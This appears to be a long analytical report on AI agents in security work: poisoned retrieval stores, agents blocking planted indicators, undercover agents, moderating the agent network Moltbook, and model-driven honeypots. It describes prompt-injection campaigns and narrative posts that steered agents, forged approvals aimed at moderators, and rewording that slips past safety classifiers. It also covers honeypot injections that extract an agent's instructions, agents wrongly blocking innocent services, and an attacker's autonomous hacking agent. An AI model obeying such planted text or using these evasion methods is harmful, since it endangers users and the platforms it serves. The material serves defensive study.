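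An agent seldom needs to identify the attacker to act. It can block an address or search for signs of a technique without knowing who is behind it, and leave attribution to people who can weigh other evidence. Their judgment matters most when attribution could lead to sanctions or criminal charges.

### Poisoned memory and document stores

Many agents save what they collect in a document store. To answer a later question, the harness searches the store and adds the best matches to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A false document in the store can therefore mislead the agent long after an attacker published it.

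Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested this on an agent that looks for ways to exploit software flaws, as an authorised tester would. Its store held 8,651 security write-ups. For each target, the researchers wrote a false one that typically conceded the flaw was real but claimed that some protection made it unusable, or recommended a method that wouldn't work. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write. None gave the model instructions; they only presented false information as research.

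Claude Opus 4.6 was given false claims about 11 real flaws. It rejected the claims about three well-known ones, including Log4Shell from 2021. The other eight had become public after the model's training, and it accepted the claims about seven of them. It rejected the claim about the eighth, in the database software Redis, by drawing on what it had learned about how the program works, although an older model had accepted that claim. A defensive agent that made the same mistakes might advise its organisation to delay urgent repairs.

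Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent could have used to disprove each claim. Models reject claims that contradict source code they can see. When the code is inconclusive, a model may still reject a claim from its own knowledge, and newer models do this more often. Claims about how an outside component behaves when it runs are the hardest to reject, and every model tested accepted them. However, the researchers assigned flaws to these categories partly by whether the models believed the claims, so the attack's perfect success rate in the last category is less impressive than it looks. They also withheld correct write-ups in some tests, which imitates the first days after a flaw becomes public but makes the attack easier than it would be later.

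On five practice challenges, telling the agent to separate claims it could check from those it couldn't cut its acceptance of the false claims from 100% to about zero. The agent had source code to fall back on in those challenges, and the instruction would help less where it had nothing. Retrieving several documents also helped, but only when the store contained a correct one. Park and colleagues warn that an attacker could defeat this defense by publishing many consistent fakes, though they didn't test it. None of the agents tried the obvious remedy of checking the component's exact version or running it to see what happened.

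An agent's own notes can also mislead it. Suppose it reads the blog post and saves only the conclusion that the address is safe. A month later, nothing in the note shows that this came from an anonymous blog. *CTIFoundry* sensibly requires every claim to be traceable to the company and the sentence that made it. The store should also link each conclusion to its source documents, so that when a source turns out to be false, the team can delete everything the agent derived from it. McHugh recommends recording whether an injection persists in memory, a configuration file or a document collection, which would show the team where to look.

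### Blocking the wrong thing

The most direct harm comes when an agent blocks an indicator that an attacker planted. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates an intrusion that starts with a fraudulent email and ends with attempted data theft. The agent responding to it can search logs, read emails and alerts, block web domains, isolate machines and reset accounts. Some of the material it reads contains planted text. Barnes tested four models on 40 incidents each.

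| Model | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target | Planted text that fitted the situation succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | 54.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | 42.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 39.2% | 20% |

Barnes counted planted text as successful when the agent put something found only in that text, such as a domain name, into a tool call, which meant the attacker had chosen a target for the agent. Crude commands to override the agent's instructions worked at most 7% of the time. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against innocent machines and services too.

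These models are about a year old, and the prompt listed every blocking tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The scoring also didn't penalize failing to stop the attacker. GPT-5.2 usually acted at about step 4 of 15, before the intruder had spread to other machines, and a real SOC might accept some wrong blocks to act that early. The right balance depends on how much damage each error does. If blocking a legitimate service does ten times as much damage as leaving a malicious address open, the agent should block only when the odds that the address is malicious exceed 10 to 1. Three independent reports in the earlier example give odds of about 7 to 1, so the agent shouldn't block on those reports alone.

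An agent that publishes its findings can create false corroboration. If the agent repeats a planted indicator in a shared feed, another organisation's agent may copy it, and the first agent may then read the copy as confirmation. An agent should therefore name the original source of every indicator it publishes and state whether it observed the activity itself. Organisations can also list services that their agents cannot block in response to outside reports, and let other blocks expire unless new evidence supports them.

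### Going undercover

Some intelligence is available only in forums where members expect to meet other criminals. An agent with an assumed identity could learn which tools are for sale, which companies' passwords are on offer and which flaws members are discussing. It could follow far more conversations than a human investigator, and in more languages. Little published evidence shows how well AI agents do this.

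Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes a related experiment from February 2026 in which a human researcher posed as an agent on a social network meant for AI agents, and nobody challenged the disguise. When the researcher asked for interviews, some accounts revealed their owners' first names and hobbies, and others on the site discussed their hardware and software. Attempts to get agents to run a command had "minimal success". The researcher couldn't tell which accounts were agents, people or spam programs, so even a sincere-looking answer was weak evidence.

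The replies also showed what an undercover agent would face. The researcher's second post drew three responses, all spam. One invited the account to join a "church" by running an installation command, another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet, and the third suggested running a command to look at a marketplace. A person could easily dismiss these, but an agent with command-line access might have followed one. An undercover agent should therefore run on a separate machine with no access to its organisation's data, and it should have only the information about its employer that it needs.

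An undercover agent could be exposed in several ways. Tenable reports that a compromise of Moltbook's database leaked the keys that control agents' accounts and may have exposed their private messages. An agent's writing may also give it away. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) told six models to give a false name while attacking test systems, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. Forum members could look for the same habits. Knowing the model wouldn't prove that an account belongs to an investigator, since criminals use these models too, but several accounts with the same style might look suspicious.

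The law limits what an agent may do inside a forum, and the limits vary between countries. In guidance from 2020, the United States Department of Justice treated joining a forum under an invented name as generally lawful, but warned against using a real person's identity, logging in with stolen credentials, or giving members information that helps them commit crimes. Giving such information is a particular risk for an agent, because forums may demand a useful contribution as proof of good faith and a model trained to be helpful may supply one. Getting a stranger's agent to run a command could also count as breaking into the stranger's computer. A person should approve the identity and the forum in advance, and the harness should block purchases, file uploads and private offers of help.

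Collecting this intelligence also raises an ethical problem. The owners whose names came up on Moltbook weren't suspected of anything, and an agent that collects thousands of conversations will gather far more about such people than one investigator would. The agent should therefore delete personal details unrelated to an attack.

### An attacker's own files

Defenders sometimes get good intelligence from an attacker's mistake. IT Brew reports that on 30 July 2026 Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an account of a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent had exposed the operation. After the attacker sent it a command over the messaging service Telegram, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory when it should have used a separate folder. This put the attacker's tool settings, access keys, target lists and session logs on the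 open internet.

Unit 42 learned from these files that the model was DeepSeek and the harness was Hermes Agent, an open-source framework. In a session from 7 May, the agent tried a published attack on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found one vulnerable system among 84, but that system's settings prevented the attack. The agent then searched for a more promising flaw and chose one in n8n, an automation program with about 647,000 installations visible online. It probed roughly 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but every form it needed required a login. The recovered session ends there. The attacker had more success by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

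This identification is much stronger than one based on techniques, because the logs recorded the agent at work. Someone could plant such files, but the attacker had emptied other folders and switched off some logging, which suggests that the exposure was an accident. OpenAI also told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign, after its safeguards had refused requests. This supports the overall description of the campaign, but not the identification of DeepSeek.

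The files leave some gaps. Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had used OpenAI's Codex in folders for developing attacks, but recovered no conversations, so it couldn't establish what Codex had done. The attacker had also deleted a list of further targets, and the total number of victims is unknown. Few defenders will get files like these. Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Say Shibboleth* that a defender who can see only the systems under attack has to infer the attacker's model and harness from the requests and commands that arrive there.

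## Moderating platforms where agents post

A moderation agent decides which posts and accounts a platform should restrict. On an ordinary social network, it protects people from abuse, fraud and spam. When the readers are AI agents, a post can also carry a prompt injection, and an agent with access to its owner's email or money may follow the injected instructions before any person sees the post. The moderation agent has to read the post too, so an attacker can target it with the injection as well.

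Attackers on such a platform also have a guaranteed audience, because agents come back to read on a timer. One operator can also run hundreds of accounts that each write in a different style. The best evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, while people may only watch. Most of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal agent on its owner's computer and can give it access to files, email and the command line.

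Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that agents return to Moltbook because of OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a list of tasks that the agent repeats at a fixed interval. Moltbook's joining instructions tell the agent to add the site to that list. By default, the agent then wakes every 30 minutes, downloads Moltbook's current instructions, fetches the newest posts and decides whether to respond. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* points out that the agent can edit its own heartbeat list. If a post persuades an agent to add a task, the agent will repeat that task even after Moltbook deletes the post.

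A moderator that reviews posts only after publication will often be too late, because replies come quickly. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied the site's first nine days and found that half of the posts that got a comment had one within 16 seconds. Within a minute, 90.3% of posts had a reply.

Moltbook's early safeguards were weak. Fortune (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Wiz gained enough access to edit any existing post and found no way to tell an agent's post from one by a person posing as an agent. Moltbook fixed the access flaw and later added a test for posters. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an account must solve a scrambled arithmetic problem within five minutes and is suspended after ten failures. A person can pass by giving the problem to a language model, and the test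 does not distinguish malicious agents from harmless ones.

*Form Without Function* (2026), which labelled 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments, found almost no downvotes and no sign that agents enforced community norms.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta praised the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026). The site is still running.

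### Registered accounts and active agents

The large numbers in news reports about Moltbook are registration counts. The site showed about 1.5 million accounts at the end of January, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a later figure of over two million. But *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that Wiz found the 1.5 million accounts belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 accounts each.

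Far fewer accounts were active. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, collected nearly half of all posts from the first three days, which came from 8,827 accounts. Zhang and colleagues counted 27,269 agents over nine days. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents in a much larger collection of over 4 million posts. None of these figures is a count of independent agents, because one owner may control many of the active accounts.

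Riegler and Gautam probably overstate the danger when they describe the silent majority as a dormant botnet (a network of machines under an attacker's control) that injections could activate. Some silent agents may read without posting, but an account that someone registered with a script and never connected to an agent can't receive an injection.

### How common injections were

Riegler and Gautam found injection attempts in 506 of 19,802 posts, or 2.6%. The most active account published 60 of these, or about 12%. Of the 60, 59 were duplicates, and the posts contained hidden requests for any agent reading them to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. Comments were more concentrated, with one account writing 17 of the 28 that contained commands for the site's programming interface. Tran's claim that a single actor was behind most of the injection activity is true only of the comments.

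Zhang and colleagues counted 15,915 attacks of all types, in about 3% of posts and comments. They classed 61.5% as commands for the programming interface, 31.9% as social engineering (manipulation through persuasion) and 3.7% as prompt injection. Riegler and Gautam counted some posts containing interface commands as prompt injections, so the lower share here doesn't mean that injections became rarer. Both studies also relied largely on matching patterns in the text, which can't distinguish an attack from a discussion of one.

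It is less clear how often the attacks worked. Agents complied in 4.9% of replies to attack posts, warned or reported in 7.5%, and treated the post as an interesting philosophical question in 17%. An agent that agreed may not have acted, and others might have obeyed without replying. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used an emotional story to draw agents to its other posts, which contained instructions for transferring cryptocurrency. Zenity couldn't confirm that anyone lost money.

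Attack posts also scored six times higher on average than other posts, but this is poor evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking system rewards attacks. Four posts with between 585,000 and 731,000 points each probably account for more than half of the attack posts' combined score, and another agent had publicly disclosed a flaw that let one account cast many votes at once.

### Zenity's campaign

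Zenity's researchers tested whether strangers' posts could steer agents. They wanted agents to open a link to a page that recorded the visitor's internet address and did nothing else.

The researchers' first post, a prompt injection written by hand, got five upvotes and a few visits before newer posts buried it. When they posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplication. They then copied the site's feed to their own server, swapped in test posts, and watched how agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus reacted. The agents mostly ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts worked much better if they told a story, such as an account of investigating how agents could work together, and ended with an open question. Mentioning things already in the agents' instructions, such as the heartbeat, also helped.

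On Moltbook, the researchers got around the limit of one post every 30 minutes by opening more accounts. They varied the wording automatically to avoid the duplicate check and used their own accounts to upvote the posts. Within a week, visitors from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries had opened the page.

Zenity concluded that hundreds of agents were active, not the tens of thousands that the site's comment counts suggested. Addresses give only a rough count of agents, since several agents can share an address and one agent can use several. A sensible agent might also open a link, so the campaign doesn't show that these agents would have sent money or run a program. However, an attacker who can bring an agent to a page can put anything on it, including text that Moltbook's moderators never see.

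Like the false diagnoses that fooled IT repair agents, the narrative posts succeeded because they fit what the agent was already doing. A moderator that looks only for commands would have let many of these posts through.

### The moderator's steps and how attackers interfere

| Step | What the moderation agent does | Matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Receives new posts and users' reports | Flood the queue, file mass false reports |
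| Classification | Compares the text with the platform's rules | Use evasive wording, address the moderator |
| Account history | Checks earlier posts and links to other accounts | Spread the work over many accounts |
| Action | Labels, hides or removes posts, restricts accounts | Provoke action against an innocent account |
| Appeal | Reconsiders a decision after an objection | Supply a misleading argument |

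Platforms usually screen posts in tiers. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes an automated classifier that labels each post safe or unsafe before readers see it. The classifier may be a small specialised model or a large language model, and both kinds label some safe posts unsafe and some unsafe posts safe.

### Evasive wording

To get a banned message past a moderator, people replace words with others that sound the same, split characters apart or use slang. If the platform blocks the post, they try again. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *EvoHarmBench*. They started with 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them, and sorted these into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises.

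For each group, an attacking language model wrote a rewriting strategy and applied it to the posts. The moderator under test judged the rewrites, and another model checked whether a reader could still recognise the harmful meaning. The attacking model then used the failures to write a better strategy, and the process ran for 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and kept the harmful meaning.

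| Moderator | All rewrites | Abuse | Gambling and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 48.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 46.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 88.8% | 78.6% | 90.5% |

The success rate against seven leading models averaged 80.3%. Training three smaller models on real moderation data barely helped. The success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one of them but rose slightly against the other two.

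These figures show how moderators do against a determined attacker, not against typical posts. The attacker started with material that had already got past a moderator once, and learned the verdict after every round. The experiment also included no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Even so, a platform whose moderator returns instant verdicts gives the same feedback to a spammer's agent, which can keep trying without getting tired.

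An attacker with a copy of the moderator can test posts on it without alerting the platform. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that attackers with such access reversed the verdicts of Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, on 80.45% of 2,000 examples. Attacks built on other models almost never worked against it. The experiment changed the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which nobody can do through an ordinary post, so it shows a weakness in the model more than a practical attack. Jian and colleagues found that their reworded posts still had some effect on moderators they were not designed for, so hiding which model a platform uses gives only partial protection.

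### Text addressed to the moderator

A post can also contain a message for the moderator, such as a false note that staff have already approved it. The log triage experiments suggest that forged approvals like this are more dangerous than open commands to ignore the rules. A moderation agent should therefore accept approvals only from the platform's own records.

On a network of agents, a moderator can question an account, which would be slow and intrusive with people. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, built a system called Bot-Mod that does this for posts that look harmless but serve a hidden aim. From the post, Bot-Mod estimates the probability of five possible intents: honest participation, hidden promotion, pushing a political narrative, getting others to reveal information, and spam. It then asks the agent up to three questions. One is about how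 the agent came to write the post, one requests details that someone could check, and one confidently accuses the agent of having an outside goal and invites a correction.

Bot-Mod doesn't ask a model whether the answer sounds honest. It calculates how likely its own model would be to produce that answer if it had each of the five intents, and updates the probabilities:

new probability of intent *t* ∝ old probability of *t* × exp(β × (*L* − *M*))

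Here *L* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under intent *t*, *M* is the usual value of *L* for that question and intent, and β is a weight of 15.4 that the researchers fitted to training data. If an answer's *L* is 0.1 above *M* for hidden promotion and equal to *M* for honest participation, the odds of promotion against honest participation rise by a factor of exp(15.4 × 0.1), or about 4.7.

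In tests set in real Moltbook communities, using agents with invented personalities and secret goals, Bot-Mod caught 67.2% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. In communities it had not been calibrated on, it caught 58.2% and wrongly flagged 7.0%.

The researchers then told the malicious agents to act harmlessly if a moderator questioned them. A language model that judged the answers directly caught 52.6% of them, down from 63.9%, because it accepted their claims of innocence. Bot-Mod's detection rate rose slightly, to 70.6%; an agent that suddenly insists on its innocence answers less like an ordinary participant.

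This is promising, but the attack was a single added sentence, and all the models involved were small. An attacker with the same open model could generate many answers and submit the one that scored as most honest. Questioning also takes about 18 model calls per item, so covering all of Moltbook's posts and comments in the nine days that Zhang and colleagues studied would have required almost a million calls a day. Most posts are harmless, so a system that flags 7% of harmless agents would wrongly flag many of them. It makes more sense to question only accounts that other evidence already makes suspicious, and not to ban anyone based on the answers alone.

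### False reports and misleading appeals

A group of accounts can report an innocent post to try to get it removed. Nobody appears to have measured how well mass false reports work against a language-model moderator. The closest experiment gives the moderator false feedback from a supposed human reviewer.

In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models classify social media posts as hateful or normal. They then sent each model a message arguing for the wrong label and asked it to decide again. Some messages only disagreed. Others proposed a different standard for what counts as hate, gave a false interpretation of the post, or did both. The table shows the accuracy of four models on one of the two datasets, before and after a message that did both.

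| Model | Harmless posts: before | Harmless posts: after | Hateful posts: before | Hateful posts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.1% | 70.6% | 77.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 80.2% | 38.9% | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 6.4% | 85.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 91.5% | 30.3% | 65.0% | 59.8% |

Three of the four models were easier to persuade that a harmless post was hateful than that a hateful post was harmless, while GPT-5.1 was about equally easy to persuade either way on this dataset. Simply disagreeing with Gemini 2.5 cut its accuracy on harmless posts to 47.2%. A model's skill at the original task was a poor guide to how well it resisted persuasion, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 began with almost the same overall accuracy. Asking a model to look again, without any argument, didn't restore its first judgment. Instructions to resist manipulation helped but didn't solve the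 problem.

A moderator may trust a report from an anonymous user less than feedback from a reviewer, but fifty reports may look like a consensus. If one owner controls all fifty accounts, the reports come from a single source. The safest use of reports is to decide which posts the moderator checks first. The moderator can then judge each post without seeing the number of reports or their wording.

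Appeals are harder, because the author may have a good explanation that the moderator needs to consider. For example, a post that looks hateful may be quoting someone to criticise them. A second model could judge the post without seeing the first verdict, and the platform could then check any factual claims in the appeal, such as whether the quoted post exists. If the two verdicts differ, a person should decide.

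### Accounts that work together

Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of those they studied. They looked for similar names, activity at the same times and duplicate text. The largest operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

Identical text under 136 names is convincing evidence of coordination, but the other signs are weaker. Agents that wake on the same 30-minute timer may post at the same time by chance, and owners who follow the same guide may choose similar names. A careful operator can also avoid all these signs, as Zenity did by giving its accounts different personalities and writing styles.

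The platform has better evidence than the posts, because it can see which owner verified each account, which addresses the accounts connect from and which of them vote for each other. It should also apply its limits to owners. If each account is allowed one post every 30 minutes, an owner with 88 accounts could publish 4,224 posts a day. An operator could get around a limit on owners by using false identities, but those take more effort to create than extra accounts under one name.

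### A warning that quotes an attack

Suppose a security researcher finds an injection that tells agents to transfer cryptocurrency. The researcher posts a warning on a site like Moltbook and quotes the injection in full so that others can recognise it. A filter that searches for injections would remove the warning. A more capable moderator would see that the researcher means well and leave it up, but every agent that read the post would then have the injection in its input, and some might obey it. An attacker could exploit this by presenting a live injection as a warning.

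Similar posts have appeared on Moltbook. Agents replied to the cryptocurrency attack with detailed warnings about how it worked. Another agent reported a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues list that post as an attack. Someone else hid a harmless instruction in a post to see which agents would reply with a set phrase. This could have been research, or an attacker making a list of easy targets. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes users on human social networks who post prompt injections to expose political bots. This practice is hard to object to when the other readers are human.

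The platform should decide whether to punish the account separately from whether the text is safe for agents to read. The author's intent matters for the first decision, but it doesn't make the text any safer.

| Action | If the post is a sincere warning | If the post is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | Everyone loses the warning | Protects agents that haven't read it yet |
| Limit its reach | Fewer agents learn of the danger | Fewer agents meet the injection |
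| Limit the account | Silences a useful source | Slows the attacker until they switch accounts |
| Strip the instructions from what agents receive | The warning survives without the exact wording | Removes the injection, if the filter finds it |

Stripping is the best choice for the researcher's post. Agents read Moltbook through a programming interface, so the platform can send them a different version while people still see the full post on the website. The agents' version would keep the warning but replace the quotation with a short description, such as "instruction to transfer cryptocurrency removed", and their owners could look up the original. The platform should mark every change so that it isn't secretly rewriting its users' posts.

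Warning labels are less effective on agents than on people. In a simulated social network, *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) placed a notice above the text of false posts, advising users not to share them. A person may stop reading at the notice, but an agent receives the notice and the text together.

Stripping would have done little about the wording of Zenity's narrative posts, which worked by arousing interest. Holding new accounts' links until the platform had checked them would have hindered that campaign more, although Zenity let its accounts age before using them. Stripping can also damage honest posts in communities where agents discuss code. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 18.4% of Moltbook posts contain language that prompts readers to act.

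 A filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would therefore damage almost a fifth of the site.

The timing of moderation matters as much as the choice of action, because removing a post doesn't undo what an agent has already read or saved. Holding each new post for a few minutes before it enters the agents' feed would give the moderator time to check it, and the delay would hardly affect agents that read every half hour. If the platform discovers an injection later, it can use its access records to notify the owners of the agents that fetched the post.

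### Wrongful removal and missed abuse

Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging a harmless agent is worse than missing a malicious one. That is reasonable for hidden advertising, where a missed post does little damage and a ban may cut someone off from a community. It is much less convincing for an injection that could empty the wallets of everyone whose agent reads it.

The platform can set a different threshold for each action. If a mistaken action does harm *W* and a correct one prevents harm *M*, the platform should act when the probability of abuse exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*). Suppose that stopping an injection prevents 20 units of harm. If wrongly stripping a quotation does 1 unit of harm, the platform should strip it whenever the probability of an attack is above about 5%. If wrongly banning the author does 60 units, it should ban only above 75%. The probability that the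 researcher's warning is an attack could easily fall between these thresholds, in which case the platform should strip the quotation without banning the researcher.

These harms are hard to estimate, and attackers can exploit a low threshold for action by getting rivals' posts altered. So the moderation agent should take small, reversible steps on its own, while a person approves bans and removals that would suppress a warning.

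People whose posts the platform removes also deserve a reason, but detailed reasons help attackers. The attacker in the rewriting experiment improved by learning from each verdict, and an operator with many agents could file thousands of appeals to get the same information. A platform can reduce this problem by limiting appeals per owner, giving the agent that posted only the decision, and sending the owner the full explanation after a review.

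## Using honeypots to detect and identify attacking agents

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so nearly every visitor is an attacker, a researcher or a program that scans the internet. A defensive agent that monitors one therefore avoids the hardest part of triage and moderation, which is finding a few attacks among much harmless activity. The defender can also choose what visitors find there to test whether a visitor is an AI agent and which model it runs on.

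### How a honeypot works

Most honeypots imitate something that attackers look for. A common choice is a server with a weak password that accepts logins over SSH, the standard service for running commands on a remote machine. The defender isolates this server from real systems, connects it to the internet and records every password and command it receives. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes two goals: keeping attackers busy, and learning about them sooner or in more detail. A decoy inside a company's network serves the second goal well, because employees have no reason to log in to it.

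Honeypots differ in how much of a real machine they contain. A low-interaction honeypot is a program that imitates a few responses. It is safe and takes little effort to run, but a careful attacker soon notices that most commands fail. A high-interaction honeypot is usually a real machine, so it is much more convincing, but the attacker can misuse it. Cowrie, a popular free program that imitates a Linux machine over SSH, falls between the two. Many owners never change their honeypot's default settings, and one team found over 19,000 honeypots online by looking for 20 standard responses.

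### What a language model adds

In a model-driven honeypot, the harness passes each of the attacker's commands to a language model, along with the earlier commands in the session. The model writes output that a real machine might have produced, which the attacker then sees. The honeypot can therefore answer commands its designers didn't foresee, although it never runs anything the attacker types.

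Tests with early models found only modest gains. In a three-week trial that Bridges and colleagues cite, attackers entered an average of 5.83 commands in the best model-driven honeypot, compared with 2.96 in Cowrie. Those averages exclude simple scanning scripts, which produced 99.2% of all activity. In another study, five computer science students judged more than 1,400 of GPT-3.5's replies and found only 52% convincing. Better models should write better replies, but some of the honeypots' weaknesses are unrelated to writing.

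| What an attacker may check | What a model can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Files, users and settings | Varied, plausible content | Matching low-level network behaviour |
| Output of commands | Replies that fit the session | Natural timing, or a display that keeps updating |
| Effects of commands | A believable success message | A real download or outgoing connection |

The hardest flaw to hide in a simulated honeypot is that commands lack some of their real effects. An attacker can tell the machine to fetch a file from a server the attacker also controls, then check whether the request arrived. The honeypot could make some real connections, but this would bring back part of the risk that led designers to choose a simulation.

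Bridges and colleagues conclude that model-driven honeypots suit AI agents better than other attackers. A script follows the same steps whatever the replies contain, so realistic text has no effect on it, and a skilled person is likely to recognize the imitation. An agent reads the replies and adapts to them. *Honeyval* (2026) supports their conclusion with tests of hacking agents against imitation websites. Most agents sent significantly more requests to the model-driven sites than to one that followed fixed rules, and the model-driven sites fooled most of them. Running the honeypot also usually cost less than running the attacker.

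Models can also analyse honeypot logs after an attack. LogPrécis, a small language model trained for this purpose, identified the attacker's broad aim behind commands (one of the tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue) with over 90% accuracy. GPT-4 reached about 72% on the harder task of naming specific techniques. Another system stores commands from a honeypot and compares them with commands on live machines, so an attack on the honeypot helps detect later attacks on those machines. These are early prototypes, and large collections of correctly labelled attacks are still scarce.

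### Attacks on the honeypot's own model

The model behind a honeypot reads whatever the attacker types, which makes it a target for prompt injection. An attacker might ask the honeypot a question that only a language model would answer, or try to make the model reveal its instructions. The model should have no tools, no real credentials and no information about the organisation it protects. A successful injection would then reveal that the system is a decoy but give the attacker little else. A model that summarises the logs needs similar limits, because attackers write an even larger share of a honeypot's log than of an ordinary log.

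Attackers can also increase the defender's costs. In the *Honeyval* tests, an agent could write one short script that sent many requests, while the honeypot needed a separate model call for each. Suppose each request and its reply add 500 tokens in total, and the honeypot sends the model the whole session each time. After 100 requests, the model has processed about 2.5 million tokens, although the session contains only 50,000. Ordinary scanning can cause the same problem even when it isn't aimed at the model. In one deployment, the normal rate of queries would have exceeded the provider's limits.

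The usual remedy is to put conventional software in front of the model as a filter. The filter recognises scanners, answers simple commands with stored replies and blocks suspected injections. It sends the model only what it can't handle, after removing irrelevant parts of the session. This also makes the honeypot respond faster, and slow replies can reveal that it is a honeypot.

### Palisade's search for AI attackers

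In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) used honeypots to look for AI agents among real attackers. Working with Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, they ran a modified version of the Cowrie honeypot on ten internet addresses in several countries. Some of the addresses had names that suggested government or defence systems.

The honeypot used two signals to identify AI agents. The first was a response to a prompt injection hidden in the login message, some files and the output of common commands. The injection instructed any language model reading it to run an unusual command, sometimes with the answer to a simple general-knowledge question. A conventional script would ignore the instruction, but a person might follow it out of curiosity, so the second signal was response time. Test agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person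 needed several seconds to read the text and type.

| Visitor | Follows the hidden text? | Responds within about 1.7 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional script | No | Usually |
| Person | Occasionally | No |
| AI agent | Often, in 2024 | Usually, in 2024 |

Neither signal is enough alone, because most scripts in the wild also responded within 1.7 seconds. If a visitor followed the first injection, the honeypot tried a second one that asked for the agent's original instructions.

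In about three months the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts and marked 8 as potential AI agents. These were only suspects, because following the hidden text was enough for a visitor to be counted. At least one also passed the timing test, with a median response of 1.7 seconds. Another often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. Agents are also extremely rare among visitors. If the test wrongly flagged one harmless script or person in every million attempts, it would produce about eight suspects even if no agents had visited.

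The real number could also be higher than eight. The test missed any agent that ignored the injection, and it covered only SSH servers that anyone could find. An attacker who used a model to plan the attack but typed the commands by hand would have looked like any other person.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public dashboard for the project, had recorded 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025. It listed 14 potential agents and 3 "confirmed" ones, which had passed both tests. The 14 were attempts rather than separate agents, since they came from only seven addresses. The rate had stayed at roughly one potential agent per million interactions.

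### What newer honeypots have recorded

Palisade's figures predate the spread of ARTEX and similar tools in 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many attackers now use agents. The best recent case comes from MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 3 December 2026, AWS described an attack on a decoy that imitated a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard way for AI agents to find and use outside tools, and the decoy offered fake tools for retrieving cloud credentials and running commands.

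*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the agent asked for the list of tools and picked the one for credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials and opened a second connection over SSH. It took 94 actions without a syntax error. *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the agent tried five ways to copy out the planted data, switching after each failure. About a quarter of its actions came less than half a second apart, but it paused for 30 to 68 seconds when it changed tactics.

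AWS concluded with moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent, reasoning that a script couldn't have used tools it had never seen. That argument is weaker for the first step, because a script could search tool descriptions for a word such as "credentials". The attacker's changes of approach are better evidence, although a person could have stepped in during the longer pauses. Moderate confidence therefore seems right. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, states as fact that the attacker was an AI agent. The pauses also show that Palisade's timing rule has become less reliable, since an agent that stops to plan for half a minute would look like a person.

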